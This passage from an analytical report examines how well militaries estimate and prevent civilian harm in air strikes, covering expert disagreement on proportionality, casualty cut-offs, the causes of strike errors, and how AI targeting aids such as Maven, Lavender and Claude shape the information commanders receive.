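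Rare disasters are even easier to miss. If 1 building in 100 in a battle zone shelters a hundred hidden civilians, and a bomb would kill them all, the risk adds an average of only one death per strike. But the al-Jadida bomb was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements supporting the Iraqi troops that day. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting such a building, the chance that at least one would hit a hidden crowd was about 56 per cent.

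A more useful briefing would give the chance of no civilian deaths, a plausible worst case, and the observation that could rule that worst case out. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, wants commanders to receive all the necessary information about expected harm and help in deciding how much weight to give it. The proportionality rule refers to expected harm but does not define how to treat a one in five chance of ten deaths, so commanders need to see the chance as well as the average.

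### Whether experts agree on proportionality

Even with an accurate forecast of deaths, the commander must compare unlike things. If attacking the warehouse would make the airfield safer for a month and kill two neighbours, the commander has no common unit for judging whether two deaths are excessive.

The philosopher Daniel Statman and his colleagues tested whether experts could apply the rule consistently, and reported that the experts could not (*Unreliable protection*, European Journal of International Law, 2020). They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, 2019).

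Participants read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. In one scenario, it could bomb the enemy's general headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it could bomb a fairly small air base for a tactical gain. In both scenarios, the target was beside a densely populated area, and no less harmful attack would achieve the same result. Participants could permit no civilian deaths, permit almost any number, name a maximum or decline to answer. The table shows the median maximum, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

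| Target | Academics | Officers | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

The figures for the headquarters come from the 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public who named a number. The table probably understates the disagreement because it omits everyone who would allow either no deaths or almost any number of deaths.

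The experts understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, a distinction the public did not reliably make. But the experts disagreed widely about how many deaths a given target could justify, and neither an academic's discipline nor an officer's combat experience explained much of the spread. Nationality explained more of it. Among both academics and officers, Americans accepted more deaths than non-Americans and disagreed more with one another. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says he had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, "but they couldn't".

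Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who comments on the study in the 2019 report, traces part of the disagreement to different guesses about the military advantage. The scenarios did not specify how many lives the loss of the headquarters would save, so one person may have imagined that it would end the war and another that it would cause a week of confusion. This is a good objection, and researchers could test it by stating the advantage in figures. But the same disagreement could also arise in real attacks, because commanders have to guess what a strike will achieve.

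Kremnitzer suggests two ways to make it easier to compare civilian harm with military advantage. A commander could ask how many of their own country's civilians an enemy would be justified in killing for a similar gain. This exposes favouritism towards one's own side, though it doesn't produce a number. Where possible, staff could also express the advantage as lives saved, which provides a common unit but requires another uncertain forecast.

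In other experiments too, people's answers depended on more than the facts of the attack. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, surveyed 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings and found that legally relevant facts affected their judgements. But *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (PsyPost, 2026) reports that in six studies with thousands of Israeli and American participants, political ideology affected how many civilian deaths people would accept.

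### The defence that only clear excess is forbidden

Some disagreement would be tolerable if the rule were meant only for extreme cases. Statman and colleagues suggest that the rule's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when they chose the word "excessive", and report that experts' answers converge in those cases.

The academics' answers about the headquarters show the limits of this defence. Of those who named a number, about three-quarters would permit an attack expected to kill 50 civilians, and about three-quarters would forbid one expected to kill just over 500. Between those numbers, at least a quarter disagree with the rest. At 100 expected deaths, for example, more than half would permit the attack and at least a quarter would forbid it. The rule therefore gives little guidance within this tenfold range, though it gives an agreed answer outside it. Statman and colleagues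 think that most real attacks fall between the extremes.

The study did not test the defence directly, because participants named the most deaths they would permit, not the number they would consider clearly excessive. They might agree more on the second number, or their answers might vary just as much around a higher figure.

The defence also works better for criminal courts than for commanders. The statute of the International Criminal Court criminalises only "clearly excessive" harm, which makes sense if reasonable experts differ so much. Additional Protocol I, which governs the commander's decision beforehand, forbids "excessive" harm without the word "clearly". A commander who attacks whenever a conviction seems unlikely is applying a weaker rule than the Protocol's. The reasonable commander standard can't determine by itself which harm is excessive, since the middle half of the experts'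 limits for the same target ranged from 50 to 500.

Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor, would therefore emphasise conduct that a court can check. In his reply to the study, he lists duties to collect intelligence about civilians, plan to reduce the harm, warn people where possible, leave the decision to the best-informed commander, and investigate afterwards. He adds that no international court has convicted anyone solely because the number of civilian deaths was excessive. Performing these duties would probably save more lives than arguing over whether the limit is 80 or 120 civilian deaths. But a commander could perform all of them and still kill hundreds of people for a minor gain, so some judgement about numbers is still needed.

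Statman and colleagues suggest that in doubtful cases states might hold fire unless their existence is at stake, in which case they would follow their best judgement. They acknowledge that holding fire can also lead to deaths. The exception could also become the usual practice, because governments at war readily describe threats as existential. Their later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, turns to virtue ethics, which would shift attention from the number to the character of the person deciding. This may help in training officers, but people of good character can still disagree about the number.

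### Casualty limits

American commanders in Iraq and Syria used cut-offs for expected civilian deaths, and the United States removed them from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The cut-offs determined who could approve a strike. If the cut-off was zero, any strike expected to kill a civilian went to a higher commander for approval. A more junior commander could approve many of these strikes if the cut-off was ten.

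Graham (2018) argues that using a cut-off value is not a war crime, but insists that commanders must apply it neither "presumptively nor conclusively". An attack below the cut-off may still be disproportionate, and one above it may be lawful. A single cut-off for a whole operation cannot match the proportionality rule, which depends on the military value of each target. With a cut-off of ten, for example, an attack expected to kill nine civilians falls below it whether the target is a single sniper or a headquarters.

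The method's labels make this easy to forget. Under the 2015 instruction, an attack is "low" if the estimate is at or below the cut-off value and "high" if it is above. If headquarters raises the cut-off from one to ten, an attack expected to kill eight people changes from high to low, although the danger to them is the same. A busy officer who hears "low" may not ask how many people that means. Staff are also tempted to adjust their estimates to fit the cut-off, as they are with a fixed threshold for certainty. Dorsey cites the cut-off as an example of numbers replacing judgement, and reports of high cut-offs in Gaza have made that concern more pressing.

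There is less evidence that a limit acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. Statman and colleagues told some participants that the attack would kill about 30 civilians before asking for their own maximum. They report that this number influenced the academics and the public but not the officers, although their statistical table marks no significant effect in any of the three groups. The estimate for officers is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for academics. An official limit might have a stronger effect than the experiment could detect because, unlike a forecast, it carries a superior's authority.

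Sarah Holewinski, a Human Rights Watch director who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, argued for keeping a number of this kind. She told Defense Daily that without one, commanders lack a "forcing mechanism" to discuss civilian harm before a campaign. A force could keep that benefit while reducing some of the danger if it used the number only to decide who must approve an attack, stopped calling attacks below it "low", and required a written reason for any expected civilian death.

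### How accurate the estimates have been

There is little public evidence on how accurate estimates of civilian harm are. Defense Daily reports that the Defense Department describes its process as rigorous and routinely updates it with analysis of weapons and strikes. But the department apparently does not systematically compare its estimates with the number of civilians killed. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, told Defense Daily that such comparisons are practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ.

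Checking the estimates could help the attacking force as well as civilians. Defense Daily notes that if estimates are too high, commanders are giving up attacks out of a false concern about casualties. If they are too low, recalibration could correct the error. The published material doesn't show which error is more common. The density tables use maximum figures and the analyst rounds up, which should make estimates too high, but stored explosives and hidden civilians make them too low.

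A single accuracy rate could also mislead. Suppose staff predict no civilian deaths in 1,000 strikes. They are right about 990, but the other ten kill 20 civilians each. The staff could report that 99 per cent of their estimates were correct, although they predicted none of the 200 deaths. A fair check would compare total predicted deaths with total actual deaths and examine the worst errors separately. It would also need investigators on the ground.

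## How often strikes go wrong and why

Nobody knows what proportion of air strikes hit the wrong target or kill civilians the planners did not expect to be there. Anyone who argues that software would choose targets better than people needs such a figure for comparison. Several reviews of American operations provide partial figures, but they reveal more about the causes of error than about its rate.

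### The main reviews

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) was probably the first broad wartime study of civilian casualties. A small team that included the analyst Larry Lewis visited Afghanistan twice in early 2010, interviewed troops and examined the coalition's casualty records. Between 2007 and mid-2009, air attacks accounted for 60 per cent of the civilian deaths that US forces caused. In July 2009 General McChrystal issued a directive demanding more restraint. Civilian casualties from air attacks in the first half of 2010 were about half those of a year earlier, even though more troops had arrived. The team gave more credit for the decline to McChrystal's constant emphasis on the directive than to its wording, which was barely new.

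Shootings at checkpoints, on patrols and from convoys then became the largest cause. The team inspected 43 such incidents from January to May 2010 and found clear hostile intent at the outset in only four. In the other 39, troops were trying to judge whether someone was a threat, and 34 of those encounters ended in civilian casualties. Soldiers reported only encounters that had escalated, and nobody counted the drivers who stopped when warned, so the share of all such encounters that harmed civilians was lower than 34 in 39.

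Lewis also wrote *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis review for the Joint Staff. He notes that reliable casualty counts for Afghanistan exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war.

A later study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University covered American operations in the Middle East and Africa from 2015 to 2017. The Pentagon released a heavily redacted version in 2019. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* summarises it. The reviewers said that American forces harm civilians mainly through collateral damage during attacks on known enemies and through misidentification. They concluded that the procedure for positive identification was sound and did not add to the risk. Lewis and a colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that interviews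 would rarely uncover misidentification because "military personnel are generally unaware of misidentifications when they occur".

The most detailed evidence comes from the journalist Azmat Khan, who sued to obtain the military's assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. In 216 of these, the military had judged the allegation "credible", meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites she found both the exact point of impact and witnesses, and she checked the witnesses' accounts against wreckage, death certificates and hospital records.

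Hathaway and Khan read the same files for their study of mistakes, so their results do not independently confirm Khan's, but the study adds a legal analysis of how the decisions were made.

### What goes wrong

Khan's article gives the following shares. "Casualties" means people killed or injured, and a dash means that she gives no figure.

| Cause | Incidents, military files | Casualties, military files | Incidents, sites visited | Casualties, sites visited |
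|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | – | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Civilians not detected | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions | – | Nearly a third | – | Half |
| Civilians entered the area after the weapon's release | Over half | 10% | – | – |

The columns do not add up to 100 per cent because one strike can have several causes. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The American staff who planned the attack expected no civilian deaths and thought that the nearest civilian structure was a shed. But displaced families were living in abandoned buildings nearby, and the stored explosives blew up. As many as 70 people died. Hawija therefore counts both as a failure to detect civilians and as a secondary explosion.

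The ranking of causes depends on whether one counts incidents or casualties. Cases in which civilians walked or drove into the area after the weapon was released make up more than half of the accepted incidents but only a tenth of the casualties. On average, they harmed at most about a ninth as many people per incident as the other cases. Aircraft cameras also record them best, so they are probably overrepresented in the military's files. A force that addressed its errors in order of frequency would start with the kind that harms the fewest people per strike.

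Misidentification, by contrast, is rare in the files, but at the sites Khan visited it was a major factor in a sixth of incidents and nearly a third of casualties. Part of that gap may come from her sample, which included only sites she could reach and where she could find survivors. The sample is also small. If the percentages refer to the 35 sites, 17 per cent is six strikes, and even a random sample of 35 would be compatible with a true share of about 8 to 33 per cent. The dissenters' argument still makes 17 per cent more believable than 4 per cent. Khan also found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance, so lack of time cannot fully explain it.

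The label "not detected" covers both families asleep indoors during Ramadan, whom no drone could have seen, and people who appeared on the video but whom analysts missed or explained away. Before a strike in Mosul in March 2016, analysts saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site. They classed the children as passing through and decided that bombing at night would solve the problem. One participant in the validation meeting objected that, given local customs about where children may play, the children probably lived there. The strike went ahead. The military later accepted that it had killed ten children, while Khan's newspaper counted 21 dead civilians. More surveillance would help with the sleeping families, but the Mosul analysts had already seen the children. They needed someone who knew the neighbourhood and whose objection they would have had to take seriously.

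Weapon effects also depend partly on planning. Khan judged that at least half of the strikes with secondary explosions that she visited had hit targets, such as bomb factories, where planners could have expected one. For Hawija, an American targeting chief told investigators that his staff spent hours "working and reworking this target" to get the casualty estimate low enough to allow the attack. Another specialist said commanders generally wanted both the complete destruction of buildings and a "low" estimate. The Dutch would fly only missions with an expected civilian toll of zero, so the strict limit led staff to adjust the calculation and did not protect the families.

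Hathaway and Khan add another category, doubtful decisions about proportionality, which they link to at least a quarter of all casualties. In one case from early 2017, planners saw three children on the roof of a house they had classed as sleeping quarters for fighters. The next day's paperwork included the children but reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the higher expected harm without approval from a higher authority. New intelligence might have justified the change, but Khan's newspaper found no sign of an Islamic State target at the site and counted twelve dead civilians.

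### Why official counts run low

The military usually investigated a strike with the same kind of aerial video that had guided it. This video could miss people hidden under a roof before the strike and under rubble afterwards. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis says that nobody knows who is inside a building before a strike or can see the effect afterwards. Crews recorded the video to check damage to the target, so it often stopped within seconds or minutes, before rescuers dared to approach. Investigators rejected one report of deaths in Mosul after viewing 82 seconds of footage. Khan established that 16 civilians had died, and the Pentagon accepted this more than three years later.

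Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Older practice was somewhat better. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) describes a review of more than 220 American administrative investigations, about one in five of which included interviews with civilians. In 2014 the military adopted a shorter assessment to cope with the volume of allegations from Iraq and Syria. Mahanty accepts that this made staff less likely to ignore a report altogether, but thinks it left the military much less able to draw lessons.

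Staff rejected more than half of the non-credible allegations because they could not match them to a single recorded strike, even though the coalition often knew that its strike logs were incomplete. In January 2017 an officer searched the logs around the nearest cemetery for a reported strike on a funeral in Mosul. But the mourners had gathered at the family's house, as is usual, and Khan found that 11 people had died there.

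Even for accepted incidents, Khan's death counts were nearly double the military's. The exception was the about 37 per cent of accepted cases that came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or other organisations. In those cases the official tolls roughly matched the outside ones, so the military could count deaths fairly accurately once someone had investigated on the ground.

This is hard to reconcile with Mahanty's account, in which 88 per cent of the incidents accepted for 2015 to 2017 came from the military's internal reports. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must rest on different sets of cases or different definitions of a report's origin. Khan had fewer than half of the assessments, and the military accepted some cases only after outsiders pressed it. If 88 per cent is closer to the truth, the official record consists mostly of what aircrews could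 see.

Independent counts also have weaknesses. Relatives may not know, or may not say, that one of the dead was a fighter, and investigators who arrive months later miss families who have left. Khan excluded the wives and children of Islamic State fighters because she could not verify their details, which lowers her totals. The military has also left some of the dead unclassified. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, it counted 16 fighters and four civilians but would not say whether another 60 people were fighters or civilians, partly because women and children had sometimes taken up arms.

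The cause assigned to a failed strike can even depend on which evidence is used. American forces reported killing 85 fighters at Tokhar, Syria, in July 2016, and later conceded that 7 to 24 civilians "intermixed" with them might have died. By that account, they had the right target but failed to see the civilians. Villagers told Khan that no fighters had been near the houses, and she documented more than 120 civilian deaths. If the villagers are right, American forces misidentified the target, and the official record counts many of the civilians they killed as enemy fighters.

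### The missing denominators

Calculating an error rate requires a count of all strikes as well as the bad ones. Daily Sabah (2018) reports rare official figures in which the coalition acknowledged killing at least 892 civilians in 29,358 strikes in Iraq and Syria between August 2014 and April 2018, or about three deaths per hundred strikes. Doubling that rate, as Khan's site visits might suggest, gives about six, but still excludes every death in the cases that the military wrongly rejected.

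Neither figure is the share of strikes that went wrong. If the 892 include the 105 people killed at al-Jadida, one bomb accounts for about 12 per cent of them. A strike can also hit the wrong building while it is empty and never enter a casualty file, or hit the right one and kill civilians whose deaths the commander foresaw and judged proportionate.

The official total also kept changing as old cases reopened. CENTCOM's report for May 2018 covered 276 completed assessments and found five credible, with 62 deaths. Eighteen of those deaths were from an April 2015 strike in Mosul, whose casualties the military had dismissed until Khan reported on it. Even the number of strikes is disputed for Afghanistan. Small Wars Journal reports that at least 456 strikes in 2016 were missing from the public American database.

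Using classified data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, Lewis found that drone attacks in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft, according to Duck of Minerva (2014), a politics blog. This counts against the assumption that crews make fewer mistakes when they have more time to watch. But the ratio alone doesn't show that drone crews had worse judgement, because commanders may have given them different targets, such as men in villages rather than fighters shooting at troops.

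All of these figures describe American or American-led air campaigns, and the newest strikes in Khan's files date from January 2018. Applying the rates to Israeli strikes in Gaza, to Ukraine or to the American campaign against Iran in 2026 would be guesswork. The causes probably apply more widely than the rates, since roofs hide people from any air force. Newer American figures are also harder to produce now that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre has given up its database of records.

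### Lawful targets passed over

Every review above starts from harm to civilians. None counts the opposite error, in which a force holds fire on a lawful target because it wrongly believes the target is civilian or is too unsure to strike. This error breaks no law, but people can die if, for example, a rocket launcher that a crew chose not to strike fires an hour later.

The same strike often makes both errors, harming civilians and missing its intended target. American bombs killed the 16 civilians in Mosul whose deaths the military at first did not accept, and left three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched. Hathaway and Khan count at least four strikes that harmed civilians while the senior figures they targeted were absent or survived.

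Comparisons of error rates are misleading if they leave out missed targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two staffs each review the same 1,000 possible targets, of which 200 are lawful. One staff attacks 150 and is wrong about 15. The other attacks 60 and is wrong about 3. The cautious staff has half the error rate, 5 per cent against 10, but it passes over 143 lawful targets while the bolder one passes over 65. The cautious staff may be no better at telling targets apart, because the bolder one might have matched its record by attacking only the 60 targets it was surest of. Likewise, a machine that makes fewer wrong recommendations than people do may be no better than they are at telling targets apart.

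In practice, forces can sometimes reduce both errors. Lewis's 2013 review found that the measures that reduced civilian casualties in Afghanistan did not appear to harm the mission or make coalition troops less safe. *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis, 2014), a study of strikes in Pakistan and Yemen based on public sources, found that mission success and civilian harm could also worsen together. In Yemen in 2013 and 2014, success against senior leaders fell while the rate of civilian casualties rose. Both studies assess missions that forces carried out, so they provide little evidence about targets that nobody attacked.

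People tend to fill gaps in the evidence with stories. Troops in a firefight at Ganjgal, Afghanistan, in September 2009 believed that McChrystal's directive had denied them air support. Investigators blamed a breakdown of communications at a higher headquarters, and the directive expressly allowed force in such a situation.

### What commanders can learn from the record

A staff can check its confidence only against the errors it hears about. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it attacks 100 targets, is 90 per cent sure of each, and is wrong about 30. Outsiders report 15 of the errors, and the military accepts five. The staff's records show 95 correct strikes, so it concludes that it was slightly too cautious, when it was badly overconfident. Such feedback is worse than none, because each round encourages the staff to attack on weaker evidence.

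A former senior official told Khan that if a team had misidentified a target or underestimated the harm, "you would almost never know", because nobody in the military went back to ask.

People learned little even from known errors. After an air attack at Farah, Afghanistan, in 2009, senior leaders ordered the services to spread its lessons, and most deploying forces heard about the attack. But the ground commander, the air controllers and a pilot involved told the 2010 study team that they knew of none of those lessons. Of fifty airmen in other discussions, only four could name any other air attack that had harmed civilians. In Khan's files, only a quarter of the accepted cases led to any further review, recommendation or lesson, and the forms had no boxes for particular causes. Units often investigated their own strikes.

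RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that Air Force accident safety investigations do not punish anyone and that their results are used immediately to prepare for the next missions. It proposes something similar for civilian harm. The 2010 team also wanted units to report near misses, in which they almost harmed civilians but avoided it. Units rarely reported these, so the military lacked a record of what good judgement looked like.

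A force could estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of its strikes. It could choose 100, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and send people to each site once it was safe. If 10 proved wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 6 and 17 per cent, which is rough but far better than any figure now public. To check calibration, staff would also have to write down how sure they were before each attack. Analysts would also need to follow a random sample of the targets that staff decided not to attack, for long enough to learn what those targets were.

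## What AI decision support changes in the information commanders receive

Nobody has a reliable error rate for strikes planned without AI, so nobody can yet show whether software does better or worse. Tracing how the software changes the information that reaches a commander is easier. A decision-support system typically detects objects in images, combines them with other reports, scores them, ranks them and displays the result. It may also estimate collateral damage or suggest a course of action, as *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes. Each step saves work but can leave out information that a careful commander would want.

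### From sensor to screen

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with software that searched drone video. Palantir later became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research centre CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who built or bought the system.

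Armed forces want automatic detection because they collect far more imagery than analysts can review. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. Maven's computer-vision models search live video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst can then confirm or reject each detection.

Software can detect a vehicle without identifying who is inside. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim. If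 he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was about its passengers. The detection had also given the commander one more vehicle to judge during the raid.

Detectors also miss objects and report objects that are not there. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first Maven models below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has since "improved dramatically" but gives no accuracy figure, and no newer figure seems to be public.

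The next step is data fusion, in which software combines detections with radar, intercepted signals, documents and database entries. Analysts used to collect these from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In 2024, CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources.

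The old arrangement was slow, but analysts knew which machine each printout came from. A marker on a fused map may combine a video frame from this minute, a phone signal from three hours ago and a database entry from 2013, and it looks as recent as the newest of them. Several of the 179 sources may also repeat the same original report.

Fusion can also attach accurate evidence to the wrong object. In an invented example, analysts are 90 per cent sure that a phone belongs to a member of a rocket crew, and the software is 70 per cent sure that the phone is in the lorry on the screen rather than the one behind it. The chance that the lorry on the screen is carrying a crew member's phone is then 63 per cent. If the display just lists the phone as one of the lorry's attributes, the commander sees only the 90 per cent figure.

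### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.9 beside a lorry may be the model's confidence that the object is a lorry, or a measure of how closely the object resembles earlier targets, which need not correspond to any probability. A commander could misread either as a 90 per cent chance that the lorry is a lawful target.

Even a score that testers have checked can mislead in a place where hostile vehicles are more or less common than in the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the vehicles in the test footage were hostile, and that 90 per cent of those scoring 0.9 turned out to be hostile. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 9. On a road where 1 vehicle in 20 is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the same score from the same model means only a 32 per cent chance that the vehicle is hostile. Commanders should therefore ask what a score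 measures, and where and when somebody last checked it against the truth.

Rankings usually combine the probability that a target is real with its importance. If a possible headquarters has a value of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being real, its expected value is 4. A checkpoint with a value of 3 and a 95 per cent chance of being real has an expected value of 2.85. The headquarters ranks higher even though it is more likely than not to be something else, and a hurried reader may take its rank as a sign that the identification is certain.

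The less likely classifications often disappear at this stage too. A model might give a building a 48 per cent chance of being a barracks, 44 per cent of being a college and 8 per cent of being anything else. If the screen shows only the most likely label, the building looks the same as one with a 95 per cent chance of being a barracks. An analyst who also saw the 44 per cent figure would know to check whether the building was a college.

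Finally, the software selects what each user sees. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes systems that keep the screen readable by tailoring their output to the user. An air defender, for example, might see only the aircraft that could be a threat and the units able to intercept them. In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a detected target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. Maven also displays information about civilians in the area, but it is unclear whether its ranking of weapons takes them into account. If it doesn't, the quickest option may be listed first, above a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb that might harm fewer civilians.

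Empty parts of the map are ambiguous as well. Sensors may have watched an unmarked house for a day without detecting anyone, or nobody may have looked at it. A better display would distinguish these cases. For each label, it would also show the date of the oldest observation behind it, the number of independent sources and the next most likely explanation. None of this is technically difficult, but it would crowd the screen and slow the decision.

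### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems are more controversial than Maven and less well documented. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked.

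Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation of the military's rules, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

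| Subject | Officers' account, April 2024 | Israeli military's reply | New York Times, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack | – |
| Error rate | About 10 per cent | No figure | – |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was male | Analysts examine each target independently | – |
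| Civilian deaths allowed per strike | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, more than 100 for a senior commander | A separate assessment for each target, and no strike if the expected harm is excessive | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20; senior commanders sometimes approved strikes endangering more than 100 |

The later reporting strongly supports the officers' account of casualty limits, but the original six sources remain the only evidence for the error rate and the review time. The two sides' descriptions of Lavender overlap more than the military's denial would suggest, because a database that cross-references intelligence can also rate each person. But the officers said that commanders in practice treated the rating as sufficient grounds for attacking junior suspects, and the military rejects this claim.

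The 10 per cent figure came from a manual check of several hundred names in late 2023, early in the war. It is the share of marked people who had little or no connection to an armed group. It doesn't include the relatives and neighbours who died with correctly identified men. It would also have changed whenever officers moved the score at which Lavender marked someone, which Abraham's sources said they did. The officers said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

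If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. Keeping errors that low across a population is hard. In a hypothetical territory with a million adults, 30,000 are fighters. A system that finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks only 1 per cent of the civilians will mark 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so 26 per cent of its list is wrong. To bring that down to 10 per cent while finding as many fighters, it could wrongly mark only about 1 civilian in 320.

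No newer accuracy figure for Lavender seems to be public. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health authorities had counted some 53,000 Palestinians killed. The military disputed the figures. Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from them because they do not separate misidentified people from bystanders and unnamed fighters.

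### Delta

Ukraine's Delta system collects reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and people on the ground, and puts them on a digital map that units share. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone operators and programmers, began developing it, and the defence ministry later adopted it for the armed forces. By 2025 the ministry was reporting that Avengers, an AI module connected to Delta, detected as many as 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. This figure may count the same tank many times, and it doesn't show how many detections were false.

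Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Gospel and Lavender because all three gather intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. But they require very different judgements. A tank near the front line is very probably a military objective, and the main doubt is which side it belongs to. A man in Gaza whose phone records resemble a fighter's may be a fighter, his brother or a policeman. Equally good software would make far more dangerous mistakes in the second case, because civilians outnumber fighters and look the same in the sensor data.

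### What Claude did in Iran

In 2026 the United States used Maven on an unusually large scale against Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. American forces had used Maven in earlier strikes. According to Airwars, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said in February 2024 that it had helped identify the more than 85 targets they had just attacked in Iraq and Syria. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes the scale and pace of the Iran operations as what was new.

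Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude contributed. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the system, that Maven, with Claude built into it, helped select and prioritise targets in real time. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Post as saying that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, and the Guardian as saying that Palantir's system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Klare writes that the combined system could list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

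CSIS describes a more modest role for language models. In its account, computer-vision models make the detections, and analysts use the language model to ask questions in ordinary English and search for patterns across thousands of detections.

These accounts could all be describing the same software. "The system suggested a target" would be true whether Claude inferred the target from raw intelligence or sorted a list that analysts had already compiled. In the first case, a reviewer looking for errors should check whether the model invented a connection between two reports. In the second, the more likely error is an old record in the list.

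In early March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school at Minab. He said the use did not break the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model cannot measure how often the model is wrong in that use.

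Claude may not have been the only language model involved. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report from June, cites a senior Pentagon official who said that the military had also used xAI's Grok in strikes on Iran. That is a little hard to reconcile with the complaint by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that the department relied on a single model before its dispute with Anthropic. They could both be right if the military added Grok later in the campaign or used it outside Maven.

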